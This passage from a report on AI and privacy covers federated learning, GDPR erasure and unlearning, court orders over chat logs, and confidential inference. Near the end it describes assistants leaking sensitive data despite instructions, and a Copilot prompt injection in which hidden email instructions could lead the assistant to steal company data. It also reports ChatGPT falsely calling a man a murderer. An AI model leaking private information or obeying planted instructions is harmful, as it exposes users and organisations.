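| With secure aggregation | The exact total | The phone's software to apply the masks, and the server not to control too many other phones |
| With noise from the server as well | The exact total, before it adds noise | The company to add the noise and keep the exact total to itself |
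| With noise from the phones instead | A noisy total | Enough other phones to add their share of the noise |

When the server adds the noise, the guarantee protects people from anyone who examines the finished model, such as a suspicious employer, but not from the company that trained it.

### Phone keyboards

Google's keyboard, Gboard, is the best-documented case. In *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023), Xu, Zhang and colleagues describe training more than twenty models for it, with 6,500 phones in each round. They estimate that between 0.8 and 16.6 million phones were available, depending on the language. Each phone's update counted equally, no matter how many messages it had.

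They give ε for seven of the models, with δ at one in ten billion. The values of ε range from 5.13 for Russian to 9.56 for European Portuguese, which had the fewest phones. In the worst case, someone with a 1 per cent suspicion about a phone's data could become 63 per cent sure from the Russian model and 99 per cent sure from the Portuguese one. These are fairly weak guarantees, but unlike VaultGemma's, each covers everything one phone contributes.

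In American English, the keyboard's private model made suggestions about as good as those of a model trained without noise. But the server added the noise, and only two of the models also used secure aggregation, which was noticeably slower. For the others, Google could in principle have looked at individual updates. Google also pre-trained the models on public web pages, so even a federated keyboard depends partly on scraped data.

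In 2026 Google moved the system's training from phones to servers. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao et al., 2026) describes how phones encrypt their training data and upload it to hardware-protected servers, which can decrypt it only for programs that Google has already published in a public log. Outsiders can read those programs and check that they add the noise.

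The new system reaches more people. For a Japanese model, the old system used data from 8.5 million of the 35.5 million available phones over 38 days, while the new one collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days. In an English test with 3.5 million phones in each group, people typed as well as before with a privacy budget one-third the size, which is roughly equivalent to lowering ε from 7.5 to just over 4.

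Google still calls this federated learning, although raw data no longer stays on the user's device, which is the feature most people associate with the term. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023) described a system that kept "typing content" on each user's device. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch #1/2025* (2025) attributes the privacy benefit of federated learning to raw data staying where it is. The new design is probably safer overall, because people no longer have to trust that Google adds the noise. But they now have to trust the processors' security, which Daly and colleagues acknowledge has known limitations.

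Apple has also built a federated system, which contributed to models for its QuickType keyboard and Siri's personalised speech recognition. Daly and colleagues mention the system but don't report an ε for it.

### Hospitals

A hospital federation has far fewer participants, and each holds many people's records. In 2022 Sarthak Pati and colleagues used scans of 6,314 patients at 71 sites across six continents to train a model that outlines a rare brain cancer. No single hospital sees enough of these patients to do this alone. The model was 33 per cent better than one trained on public scans at outlining the part of the tumour that surgeons can target.

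In *Personalized Federated Framework for OMOP-CDM MultiHospital Data*, Manjah, Remacle and colleagues tried to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. In one of their tests, sites that trained alone scored 0.731 on average, where 1 is perfect. Federated averaging raised this to 0.842, close to the 0.86 they got by pooling all the records. They used artificially divided and synthetic records, so the results may be worse in real hospitals.

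In practice, hospitals' data come in different formats, so part of the work is agreeing on what the data mean, according to Pastor (2026) in *Óscar Pastor (UPV-VRAIN)*, an interview about the European cancer project UNICA. The shared model can also work less well for patients at some sites than at others. *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning* (Boutros, 2026) lists this risk among the method's trade-offs.

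A formal guarantee is also harder to achieve here than on phones, because several thousand patients are a small crowd to hide in.

### Training large language models

The keyboard models in Xu's study have at most 6.4 million weights. At four bytes per weight, a phone that uploads one megabyte per second can send the largest in about 26 seconds. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes even at two bytes per weight, and the same phone would need 39 hours to upload it once. The phone also lacks the memory to hold the model, let alone train it.

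Federated training of large models is therefore a job for institutions. In *Photon*, Sani, Iacob and colleagues (2024) trained models with up to 7 billion weights from scratch. Each participant took many training steps between exchanges, which cut communication by a factor of 64 to 512 compared with standard methods. The models predicted text slightly better than conventionally trained ones. Each participant needed specialised AI chips, enough memory for the whole model and a connection of about 2.5 gigabits per second. To reduce communication during fine-tuning, *Beyond Parameter Aggregation* (2026) proposes that participants share their models' answers to public questions instead of the weights.

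Uneven data across sites seems manageable, at least for fine-tuning. *From Pilots to Production* (Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) describes how four American supercomputers fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights, each on different kinds of chemistry task. After eight rounds, the shared model did better than any site's own model. Waiting for computing time was a bigger problem. In a smaller trial without reserved time, waits in the sites' job queues varied unpredictably and could take up most of the total time.

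Many of the biggest projects that spread training across the internet exist to combine computing power that no participant has alone, not to protect privacy. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes what seems to be the largest, which anyone with suitable hardware could join. The table compares it with two similar projects and with a federation of three American nuclear weapons laboratories (Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore), which can't easily share their data.

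| Project | Weights | Training text | Reason for spreading the training |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion tokens | Computing power |
| Psyche Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion tokens | Computing power |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion tokens | Computing power |
| Three weapons laboratories | Up to 70 billion, starting from Llama 3 | About 2 billion tokens in the public test | Keeping each laboratory's data on site |

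Covenant-72B scored 67.1 per cent on a test of general knowledge, slightly above Meta's Llama 2 70B, a conventionally trained model from 2023. Its participants downloaded the same public collection of web text, so there was no private data to protect. They also made their updates available to every other participant, and a validator checked a sample to see whether they improved the model. An open project needs such checks to catch cheats, but secure aggregation would have made them impossible because it hides individual updates to protect privacy.

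The three laboratories come closest to using federated learning to keep data confidential while training a large model. They first tested their system by continuing to pre-train Llama models on recent research papers, then used it on their own documents. Sandia's first set of documents had about 150 million tokens, according to a presentation by Sandia National Laboratories (2026). The sites exchange only weights. But Kotevska and colleagues, some of whom work on the project, say that nobody has yet measured how much information such weights leak under realistic conditions at this scale, and that improved methods for adding noise have worked only in controlled settings.

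So a few well-equipped institutions can train a large language model together, but nobody has shown that they can pre-train a competitive one from scratch on private data with a meaningful ε. Controlled studies often use much smaller models. *Evaluating Federated Pre-Training* (2026) used one with 16 million weights. Even Covenant-72B is small compared with conventional projects, such as one that began in August with 535 billion weights and a plan to train on 18 trillion tokens (Hall, *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, 2026).

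Federated pre-training would also not protect the woman whose forum post is on the open web, because the post was never only on her phone and any participant with a crawler can copy it.

### Who decides what the model learns

None of these protections stops a company from steering its users. The company could use federated learning to predict when each user is most likely to buy something on impulse, even if the server saw only masked totals and ε was as low as 1.

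The method might make such steering more effective, because it lets companies train on data that they would not dare to collect. The documented uses of Google's keyboard system are harmless, such as autocorrection, and people can opt out. Google's public log is another safeguard, since a program that predicted impulse purchases might attract attention. But the log only lets people see Google's decisions, not take part in them. Daly and colleagues write that a federated system should give "clients" full control over which programs may use their data, but on a phone the client is software that Google wrote.

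Hospitals in a federation can instead choose the purpose themselves. They might agree to train a model that outlines tumours and refuse one that predicts which patients are unprofitable. Sani and colleagues note that one of the institutions, or a trusted third party, can run the server. Kotevska and colleagues describe a system where independent reviewers sign each program and every site decides which reviewers to trust, so no central body can force a site to run a program.

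A hospital that leaves a federated project can't take back what the model has learned from its patients. *FlexOlmo* (2025) largely solves this by having each data owner train a separate part of the model on its own computers. Whoever runs the model can then leave that part out without retraining the rest. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, go further by splitting a model so that no participant holds all of it. They argue that this allows a model to be "collectively owned", although the participants would still need rules for its use.

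Such federations are difficult to set up. According to Kotevska and colleagues, they fail most often because of poor coordination, and contracts and approvals delay them more than technology does. A hospital's interests can also differ from its patients'. The woman with epilepsy might object if her clinic joined a federation to predict who will miss appointments, then gave those patients the worst slots. Members of the Swiss cooperative MIDATA decide which research projects may use their health data and vote on how the cooperative is run. MIDATA is not a federated training system, but if her clinic's federation had to ask a similar body before training a model, she would have a vote on what the model was for.

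## Correcting and erasing personal data in a trained model

Even people who had no say in a model's training have the right under the GDPR to have personal data about them erased (Article 17) and inaccurate data corrected (Article 16). Erasure is one of the rights people exercise most often, according to the EDPB. Both rights are much harder to apply to a trained model than to a database.

The woman with epilepsy might ask a developer to erase what she wrote in 2014, even though it is all true. She is entitled to erasure if, for example, the developer used the post unlawfully, or if she objects and the developer has no overriding reason to keep using it. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian man, has a different problem, because what ChatGPT wrote about him was false.

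### The Holmen complaint

Holmen asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had tried to murder the third, and was serving 21 years in prison. He has never been accused of any crime, but he does have three sons and his home town is Trondheim, where the story was set.

In March 2025 noyb (2025) complained to Norway's data protection authority on Holmen's behalf. The complaint relies on Article 5(1)(d), which requires controllers to take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data. noyb asked the authority to make OpenAI delete the answer and fine-tune its model to be accurate about Holmen, and suggested a fine.

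It isn't clear how the model got the true details. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen* points out that noyb published a screenshot but not the whole conversation, in which Holmen had already asked about his brother. The Decoder could not reproduce the answer. noyb says the answer also appeared in other accounts, but hasn't published evidence.

OpenAI told the BBC that the case concerned an earlier version of ChatGPT (*Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*). In *AI hallucinations* (2025), noyb accepts that the chatbot stopped calling Holmen a murderer once it began searching the web for people, but argues that the false information may still be in the model. No authority has ruled on this. Ireland's Data Protection Commission had taken over the case by the end of June 2025, and noyb still listed it as pending in late November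 2026. An earlier complaint, about a public figure's date of birth, also went to the Irish commission and was still pending in late 2025, according to noyb. OpenAI said in that case that it could block the wrong date on certain prompts but could not correct it.

The Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) describes how one complaint ended. In June 2023, someone asked OpenAI for all the personal data about them that it had used in training. OpenAI explained that its training data has no index of people. It searched for the person's email address and found nothing, but said that such a search would not find everything about them. It also promised to filter their verified personal data out of future training runs. The person didn't answer the regulator's last letter, so the regulator treated the dispute as settled. A search by email address would miss the woman's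 post, which contains a username instead.

### Why deleting the file is not enough

Deleting a post from the training set stops the developer's next model from learning from it. The current model stays the same, because its weights are in a separate file. The developer can't simply subtract the post's effect from those weights either, since each step of training starts from the result of the one before.

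A simple model might have a single weight that starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each number it receives. Given 4, 8 and 2, the weight moves to 2, then 5, then 3.5. The person who supplied the 8 now wants it erased. The 8 raised the weight by 3, so the developer might subtract 3, leaving 0.5. But a model trained on only 4 and 2 would have ended at 2. Subtracting 3 doesn't undo the 8's effect on how far the weight moved when the 2 arrived. A language model has billions of weights and goes through many thousands of such steps.

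### Retraining all or part of the model

The dependable remedy is to train a new model without the post. Researchers call an unlearning method "exact" if it has the same probability of producing any given model as this retraining does. By the usual estimate, training a model like Chinchilla takes about 6 × 10^23 operations, so no developer will retrain for each request, but developers could collect requests and handle them together. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, accepts periodic retraining, according to PPC Land's *CNIL finalizes recommendations for AI system development under GDPR*. Companies often replace their models anyway, so periodic retraining is less of a burden than it sounds, provided that they also retire the old models.

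SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training) reduces the computation needed for exact unlearning. In *Effective implementation of data subjects' rights*, an expert report for the EDPB, Shrishak (2025) calls it the best-known approach. The developer divides the training data into, say, 20 equal shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines their answers. If the woman's post is in shard 7, only the model trained on that shard has learned from it. The developer deletes the post and retrains that one model, which takes 5 per cent of the original computation. Saving copies of each model during training reduces the computation further, because the developer can restart from the last copy made before the model trained on the post.

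The saving shrinks as requests accumulate. If k requests fall on shards at random:

expected share of shards to retrain = 1 − (19/20)^k

| Requests handled together | Shards to retrain, on average | Share of full retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 8.0 | 40% |
| 20 | 12.8 | 64% |
| 100 | 19.9 | 99% |

Deleting one person's ten posts, scattered across the data, has the same effect as deleting one post from each of ten people. The developer can avoid much of this by keeping the whole forum in one shard, and Shrishak suggests grouping the data that people are most likely to want deleted.

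The bigger drawback is that the models would be worse. If 20 models of Chinchilla's size shared its 1.4 trillion tokens, each would train on only 70 billion. According to Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, each would have a loss of about 2.15, compared with 1.94 for one model trained on all the tokens. Combining their answers would recover some of the difference, but the company would have to run 20 models for every question. *Unlearning in LLMs* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026), a survey of the field, describes SISA as rarely practical for large language models. It works much better on simpler systems. Shrishak reports that developers can remove a person's data exactly and efficiently from some product recommendation systems, so the woman's shopping profile is easier to erase than her forum post.

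Retraining might not help Holmen. As far as anyone knows, no document in the training data calls him a murderer, so there is nothing to remove. Shrishak treats correction as erasing data and then adding new data, which suits a wrong entry in a record but not a fabricated claim. A model that has learned less about a person may even produce more fabrications, as VaultGemma did when it wrote encyclopedia articles.

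### Adjusting the weights

Approximate unlearning starts from the finished model and changes its weights until the unwanted information seems to have gone. The simplest version reverses the sign in the training rule:

new weight = old weight + (step size × gradient for that weight)

Each adjustment now makes the model worse at predicting the woman's post. The loss, −ln p, has no upper limit, so the process has no natural stopping point. The weights that encode her post also help with grammar and medicine, so changing them can damage those abilities too. Lizzo and Heck describe the method as notoriously unstable. Later versions therefore train the model on other text at the same time, to preserve its other abilities. Some methods instead teach the model to answer "I don't know", or scramble its internal response to the unwanted subject.

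*Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) proves that methods that use only the model and the data to be deleted cannot always match retraining. The lender's salary cut-off from the discussion of data minimisation is an example. It was €34,500, halfway between Ben's €48,000 and Carla's €21,000. If Ben asks for erasure, the new cut-off depends on the next-lowest salary among those who repaid. That is Anna's €52,000, which gives €36,500, but a lender that had kept only the old cut-off could not calculate this.

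A developer may have to keep more data about everyone to delete one person's properly, which conflicts with data minimisation. The CNIL says in *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* that a developer unable to identify the people in its data need not keep that data just to answer their requests. That is reasonable, but it means those people may never get exact erasure.

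### Filters

An output filter checks each answer before the user sees it and blocks any that contain something they shouldn't. A company can add one in hours without changing the model's weights.

Filters that block names are crude because they affect everybody who shares a name and miss answers that describe a person without naming them. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped whenever it was about to write certain names, including David Mayer and Brian Hood. Hood is an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI because the chatbot falsely said he had been to prison. OpenAI said that a tool had flagged David Mayer by mistake. PPC Land reports that the CNIL prefers general rules against producing personal data over lists of blocked names.

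A filter also can't help if the information comes from outside the company's own product. *CNIL's Recommendations on AI and the GDPR* notes that personal data in an answer may come from a database that a third party connected to the model, in which case the person the data is about has to ask that third party to correct or erase it.

### Whether unlearning works

In 2024, Pratyush Maini and colleagues created TOFU, a test built on 200 invented authors. They fine-tuned a model on 20 questions and answers about each author, then tried to make it forget some of the authors and remember the rest. Because the authors don't exist, the researchers could be certain that a comparison model had never been trained on information about them. MUSE, a test that Weijia Shi and colleagues published the same year, used news articles and *Harry Potter* books. Most of the eight methods they tried reduced verbatim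 copying, but often damaged the model's other abilities and worked poorly when removal requests came one after another.

Both tests are easier than a real erasure request because the researchers know exactly which text to remove. Pratiksha Thaker and colleagues found that small, harmless changes to the questions in popular tests could bring back information that had apparently been erased.

Asking repeatedly can also recover removed answers. *REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) tested seven removal methods on 400 TOFU questions. After one method, SimNPO, a small model leaked 2 per cent of the removed answers when asked once, but 45.25 per cent when asked 1,000 times. Two other methods leaked only 1.75 per cent after 1,000 tries. An answer counted as leaked if any of the 1,000 responses was right, and someone who didn't already know the answer would not know which response to believe.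 Still, a developer that tests its model by asking each question once could badly overestimate how much it has removed.

Further training can also undo unlearning. In 2024 Shengyuan Hu and colleagues showed that a model could again reproduce passages from *Harry Potter* after fine-tuning on general information about the books. Compressing a model can have the same effect. In 2025 Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues found that models retained an average of 21 per cent of the knowledge they were supposed to have lost, and 83 per cent after the researchers rounded the weights to save memory. Unlearning had changed many weights so slightly that rounding erased the changes.

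Bruce Lee and colleagues (2025) report the most encouraging result on durability. They made a model suppress an ability, then trained a partly randomised copy to imitate its answers. The copy had little chance to pick up the ability because the original no longer showed it. On simple language and arithmetic tasks, the copy resisted relearning about as well as a model retrained without the data, and it took 60 to 80 per cent as much computing. That saving is far smaller than developers hope for from approximate methods.

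What the model says after the information is removed matters more to someone in Holmen's position. Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, tested nine unlearning methods and found problems with all of them, though their questions covered hazardous knowledge rather than people. Some models gave made-up information in place of what had been removed. Others had learned to say "I don't know" but still picked the right answer in multiple-choice tests. Gu and colleagues then developed ReVa, a method that trains a model to acknowledge that it lacks the information. With ReVa, the model declined both a question and a follow-up nearly twice as often as with the next best method. If a chatbot reliably acknowledged that it knew nothing about Holmen, he would have most of what he wants.

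### What an outsider can verify

A regulator can't rely on querying a model to confirm that data has been erased. Membership inference, which tests whether particular data was used in training, barely works on large models, so a model that passes the test after an erasure might also have passed it before. Inspecting the weights isn't enough either. Shrishak cites research showing that two models trained on entirely different data can end up with similar weights.

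Tests can miss even a genuine deletion. In *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning*, Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained 502 models so that they knew for certain which examples each had never seen, but their tests still missed many of the deletions. For 7.8 per cent of the examples, they could detect the deletion only by examining more of the model's internal activity, which an outsider using a chatbot can't see. They also tried 20 unlearning methods on a very simple task involving coloured shapes, and only retraining from scratch worked for every example.

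A regulator should inspect the developer's records as well as its model. Logs can record which data went into a training run, so the regulator can use them to check that a particular post was not included.

Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) point out in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* that information erased from a model may remain in an assistant's saved memories, search indexes or temporary copies, any of which can reintroduce it. They conclude that testing the model alone can't establish that the whole system has forgotten something, or that it will stay forgotten after later updates.

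### What the law could accept

The strictest reading of Article 17 seems to go too far, because it would require the developer to remove every trace of the post's influence. The right covers personal data, and a tiny change in how a model writes about illness is not information about the woman. The EDPB's test for anonymous models is a better standard. A model that passes it contains no personal data for her to have erased.

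It is harder to say whether a filter would be enough. Hamburg's regulator thinks that models contain no personal data and that only the chatbot's answers matter. noyb replies that the GDPR applies equally to data a company holds internally and data it shows people. The CNIL accepts filters when retraining would be disproportionate. A developer might also cite the search engine cases, in which Google only had to hide a link to somebody else's page, which stayed online. But the developer trained the weights itself, so its position differs from Google's.

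A filter is easier to justify when the problem is a false statement, because the harm comes from people reading it and there may be no stored sentence to correct. A task force of EU data protection authorities concluded in May 2024 that warning users that the chatbot makes mistakes is not enough. In Holmen's case, the Irish regulator could ask OpenAI to test its current models with web search switched off. If they still call him a murderer, web search has only hidden the problem.

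### Orders to delete whole models

American regulators have sometimes avoided these difficulties by ordering a company to destroy the model. In 2021 a settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) required Everalbum, a photo storage company that had used customers' pictures to develop face recognition, to delete the models as well as the photographs. In 2022 WW, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to delete algorithms built on data that its diet app had collected from children without their parents' consent. The FTC imposed a similar requirement on the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in 2023, over face recognition in its shops.

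These orders address unfair collection, whether or not the data can leak. They also deter companies better than a small fine, because a company that loses the model can't profit from what it took. But each order concerned a specialised system built largely on the disputed data. Destroying a chatbot used by hundreds of millions of people because its training set included one forum post would be disproportionate. Destroying it would be easier to justify if the developer had knowingly scraped thousands of patient records.

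A developer cannot recall a model that the public has downloaded, even if ordered to. Article 19 of the GDPR requires a controller that corrects or erases personal data to tell everyone who received the data, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. A developer that sells access to companies can send them a new version, and the CNIL says the developer may require them by contract to use it. But a developer that puts a model's weights on a public website may not know who has them, and people can fine-tune their copies and pass them on.

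Anyone can download the weights of Apertus, a Swiss model. Its developers publish a file that reflects the deletion requests they have received, which users can apply as a filter on the model's answers. They advise users to download a new version of the file every six months. Most developers offer less, but users don't have to apply the filter, and someone looking for the information people asked to have deleted would not apply it.

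## Processing prompts without exposing them to the provider

Erasure would matter less if companies held less of what people tell them. Opting out of training does not stop OpenAI from reading or storing a user's chats. Employees, contractors, hackers and courts may get access to the stored copies. In September 2026, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action alleging that staff at outside companies review millions of conversations without consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*.

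### What a court can demand

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 over the use of its articles in training. The Times and other publishers wanted users' chats as evidence of how often ChatGPT reproduced their work. On 13 May 2025, a court in New York ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data", as quoted in OpenAI's objection to the order, *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al Entry 598* (2025).

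The order covered temporary chats and answers sent to business customers' software, according to LexBlog's *Too Big to Preserve* (2025). Willison's *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* notes that OpenAI had previously kept these for 30 days. If the woman with epilepsy had used a Temporary Chat that June to ask whether her medicine was safe in pregnancy, OpenAI would have had to keep the conversation, although it had nothing to do with newspapers. OpenAI's duty to save new chats ended that September, but it still had to keep those it had already saved under the order.

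The publishers also asked for a sample of 120 million chats. OpenAI offered 20 million with identifying details removed, and the publishers accepted, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. OpenAI then resisted handing over all 20 million. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered it to, finding that the logs were relevant and the privacy safeguards sufficient (eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs*). A district judge upheld the order in January 2026.

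Removing names from chats is a weak safeguard, since Lermen and colleagues showed how cheaply an AI agent can identify anonymous writers. Removing much more can make the chats useless as evidence. *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT* (Сизов, 2026) reports that OpenAI's sample in a copyright lawsuit allegedly contained so many redactions that the court called it unusable. In July 2026 the publishers suing OpenAI asked for sanctions, accusing it of deleting logs and hiding its search tools (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). The case was still awaiting summary judgment in early November (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

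The publishers had a fair reason to want the chats, because it is hard to prove what a chatbot reproduces without seeing its answers. But a court can override a promise to delete data. A provider that can't read or store prompts has much less to hand over.

### Running the model on the user's own device

The simplest way to keep a prompt from the provider is to run the model on the user's phone or laptop. The main limit is memory. Apple's 2025 model for iPhones had about 3 billion weights, compressed to 2 bits each, so it took up roughly 0.75 gigabytes. A model with 9 billion weights at 4 bits each needs 4.5 gigabytes, which is easy for a good laptop but a lot for a phone that is also running other apps. The processor also has to read nearly all the weights for every token, so a phone that reads 60 gigabytes a second could produce at most about 13 tokens a second with the 9-billion-weight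 model.

Small models can now summarise messages, translate and draft replies well. On general knowledge, Qwen3.5 9B comes within seven percentage points of the much larger Gemma 4. The gap is wider on long tasks with many steps. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, published in June 2026, describes new models that run partly on the device and partly on servers. The tasks that go to the servers include "agentic tool-use and complex reasoning". Apple has a strong incentive to keep work on the phone, where it doesn't pay for the computing, so its use of servers for these tasks is good evidence that phones still can't handle everything.

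People who run a model locally still have to trust the makers of the device and the app. They can check roughly by disconnecting from the internet and seeing whether the assistant still works, although an app could save their prompts and send them later. Anyone who steals and unlocks the device can read whatever the assistant has stored there.

### One prompt on Apple's servers

Ordinary encryption protects a prompt on its way to the provider, which then decrypts it. Trusted hardware is meant to stop the people who run the server from reading the prompt even while the model is using it. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains how this works for requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. Suppose the woman asks her phone to plan a journey to her neurologist:

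1. The phone prepares a request with her prompt and the model it needs. It leaves her identity out of the routing information, and a relay run by another company hides her internet address.
2. Apple's system suggests a few servers. Each one sends an attestation, a signed report of the software it is running. The report contains a fingerprint of the software, a number that changes if anyone alters the program.
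3. The phone compares the fingerprint with a public log of Apple's releases. If it finds no match, it sends nothing.
4. The phone encrypts the request so that only the servers it has checked can decrypt it.
5. One server decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes her data. Administrators can't log in remotely, and the server changes its storage keys at every restart, which makes anything left on the disk unreadable.

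This would also make it harder for Apple to secretly comply with an order like the one OpenAI received. To save prompts, Apple would probably have to change the software, and phones would reject the new version until its fingerprint was in the public log. Outsiders would notice the new entry, but they might not learn what had changed right away, because Apple allows itself up to 90 days to publish the software.

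The promise to keep nothing applies only to prompt processing. *PCC* (2024), by the security firm Trail of Bits, points out that if Apple trained models on the prompts, the weights could retain some of the data.

### Google's version, and what auditors found

Google's system also uses encryption, attestation and a relay that hides the user's address. According to Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), the system discards the user's data when the session ends, and no one else, "including Google", can access it.

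At Google's request, the security firm NCC Group spent 100 working days reviewing Private AI Compute, Google's system for processing prompts in the cloud. The user's phone trusts a key that Google holds, and a central Google system decides which servers may use it. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang et al., 2025) concluded that a single rogue employee could not get at users' data, but that Google could if it decided to "as a whole organization". Anderson and colleagues consider this unavoidable, because whoever builds the chips can always add a way to copy data out.

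The reviewers also found a timing weakness that might reveal who had sent a request, though they thought it would be hard to exploit. Their review didn't cover the phone apps or the AMD technology that isolates some of the servers. At the time, Google published fingerprints of its software but did not yet let outside experts inspect the attestation reports.

Apple's design is easier for outsiders to check, but Apple still writes the software on both the phone and the servers. It also pays for independent audits of how it prepares and protects the servers, most recently for the year to April 2026. Apple says these audits give no assurance about its AI services.

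### Weaknesses in trusted hardware

Attestation shows which software a server is running but not whether that software is secure. In 2026 a researcher found a flaw that let an attacker write files on one of Apple's servers as it started up. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that Apple paid a $150,000 reward for the discovery. In a test, the researcher redirected the server's logs, which revealed which app made each request and the length of the prompt, according to Cyber Security News' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Enables Root File Writes*. The published accounts don't mention the text of any prompts, but the name of an app such as a seizure diary could reveal a user's medical condition.

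The altered server still passed attestation because the check didn't cover the files the attacker had added. Apple has fixed the flaw, and the researcher tested it only in a simulated server that Apple provides for such research. The discovery supports Apple's openness, since an outsider could hardly have found the flaw in a system that only Apple could examine.

Physical attacks are harder to fix. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built a device for less than $1,000 that records the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. Intel's encryption always turns the same data at the same place in memory into the same scrambled text. By looking for repeats, they recovered the key used to authenticate the server's attestation reports. They could then forge reports and run programs with no protection while still passing the checks, including those for Nvidia's AI chips.

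Intel and AMD don't claim to protect against someone who can open the machine. The attack is therefore a serious problem if a stranger runs the server, and a smaller one in a well-guarded data centre. It matters to Apple because the company announced in June 2026 that some of its requests would go to Google's data centres, on machines with Intel processors and Nvidia chips. Apple keeps a record of every such machine and, for the most sensitive components, requires attestation from at least two independent manufacturers. Forging Intel's reports alone should not be enough to get past these checks, but users now depend on more companies.

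Trusted hardware slows AI models only slightly when it is configured well. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same models with the protection on and off. A well-configured system lost about 1 to 3 per cent of its speed, and a badly configured one lost 30 to 40 per cent. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company in this business, but a survey, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), also reports a small slowdown, under 7 per cent for a model with 8 billion weights.

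### Computing on encrypted data

With fully homomorphic encryption, the server computes on the encrypted prompt without decrypting it, then returns an encrypted answer that only the user can read.

A toy encryption scheme shows how a provider can process values without seeing them. The user picks a secret number, say 1,009, and hides each value by adding a random multiple of it. To decrypt a result, the user divides it by 1,009 and keeps the remainder.

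- 6 becomes 6 + 3 × 1,009 = 3,033
- 7 becomes 7 + 5 × 1,009 = 5,052

The server adds the scrambled numbers and gets 8,085, which leaves a remainder of 13, or 6 + 7. If it multiplies them, it gets 15,322,716, which leaves a remainder of 42, or 6 × 7. The server has done the arithmetic without learning any of the original numbers.

Language models consist mostly of additions and multiplications, and the server can approximate the other steps with them. But the toy version is easy to break, so real systems also add small random errors to the scrambled numbers. These errors grow with each calculation, so the server has to keep reducing them before they corrupt the answer, which takes a lot of computing.

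*Cachemir* (2026) reports generating one token under encryption in 1.61 minutes with the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 on graphics chips. At that rate, a 100-word answer, or about 133 tokens, would take more than three and a half hours. If an ordinary server produces 50 tokens a second with the same model, the encrypted version is nearly 5,000 times slower. But progress is fast. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) reports running a 128-token prompt through all the layers of the same model on a single Nvidia chip.

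The table compares the three designs.

| Design | Whom the user still has to trust | Main weakness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model on the device | The makers of the device and the app | Theft or malicious software | A smaller, less capable model |
| Trusted hardware | The chip makers, the authors of the server software and whoever guards the building | Software flaws and physical attacks | A few per cent of speed if well configured |
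| Encrypted computation | The user's own device and the mathematics | Far too slow for a chatbot | Thousands of times slower |

For now, trusted hardware is the only one of the three approaches that can protect prompts to the largest models at a reasonable cost. Encrypted computation would require the least trust, but a provider that can't read prompts also can't check them for misuse. Trusted hardware avoids this problem because safety filters can run inside the protected system, as Google's already do.

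### Assistants that remember and act

An assistant that manages someone's life needs far more information than that person types into one prompt. If the server keeps no data between requests, the woman's phone would have to store the assistant's memory and send the relevant parts with each request. Those parts might include her sister's messages as well as her own.

Protecting the server also doesn't control what the assistant does with the information. Suppose she asks it to move Thursday's team meeting because she is seeing her neurologist. It needs her calendar to find another time and her email account to write to her manager. If it mentions the neurologist in the email, her employer learns something she has hidden for years, even though the encryption worked.

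In 2024 Yijia Shao and colleagues tested how often assistants make this kind of mistake. Their test, PrivacyLens, uses 493 situations based on Nissenbaum's account of privacy. In each one, the model receives the emails or notes that an assistant has gathered for a task and has to write the final message. GPT-4 leaked sensitive information in about 26 per cent of cases and Llama 3 70B in about 39 per cent, even when instructed to protect privacy. The models were much better at answering direct questions about whether sharing the information would be acceptable than at withholding it.

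Those models are old, but newer ones have also done badly in harder tests. In 2025 Gurusha Juneja and colleagues had AI agents work together on 200 tasks, such as negotiations, that involved private information. GPT-5 leaked up to 35 per cent of the sensitive information and Gemini 2.5 Pro up to 51 per cent, despite explicit instructions not to share it. Leaks were unusually hard to avoid in these tasks because the agents needed the private information to complete them, so the figures probably overstate how much an assistant would leak in everyday use.

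Attackers can also trick an assistant into revealing private data. In 2025 Microsoft fixed a flaw in its 365 Copilot assistant that could have let an attacker steal a company's data by emailing hidden instructions to an employee. The employee didn't have to click on anything, because the assistant might read the email while answering an unrelated question.

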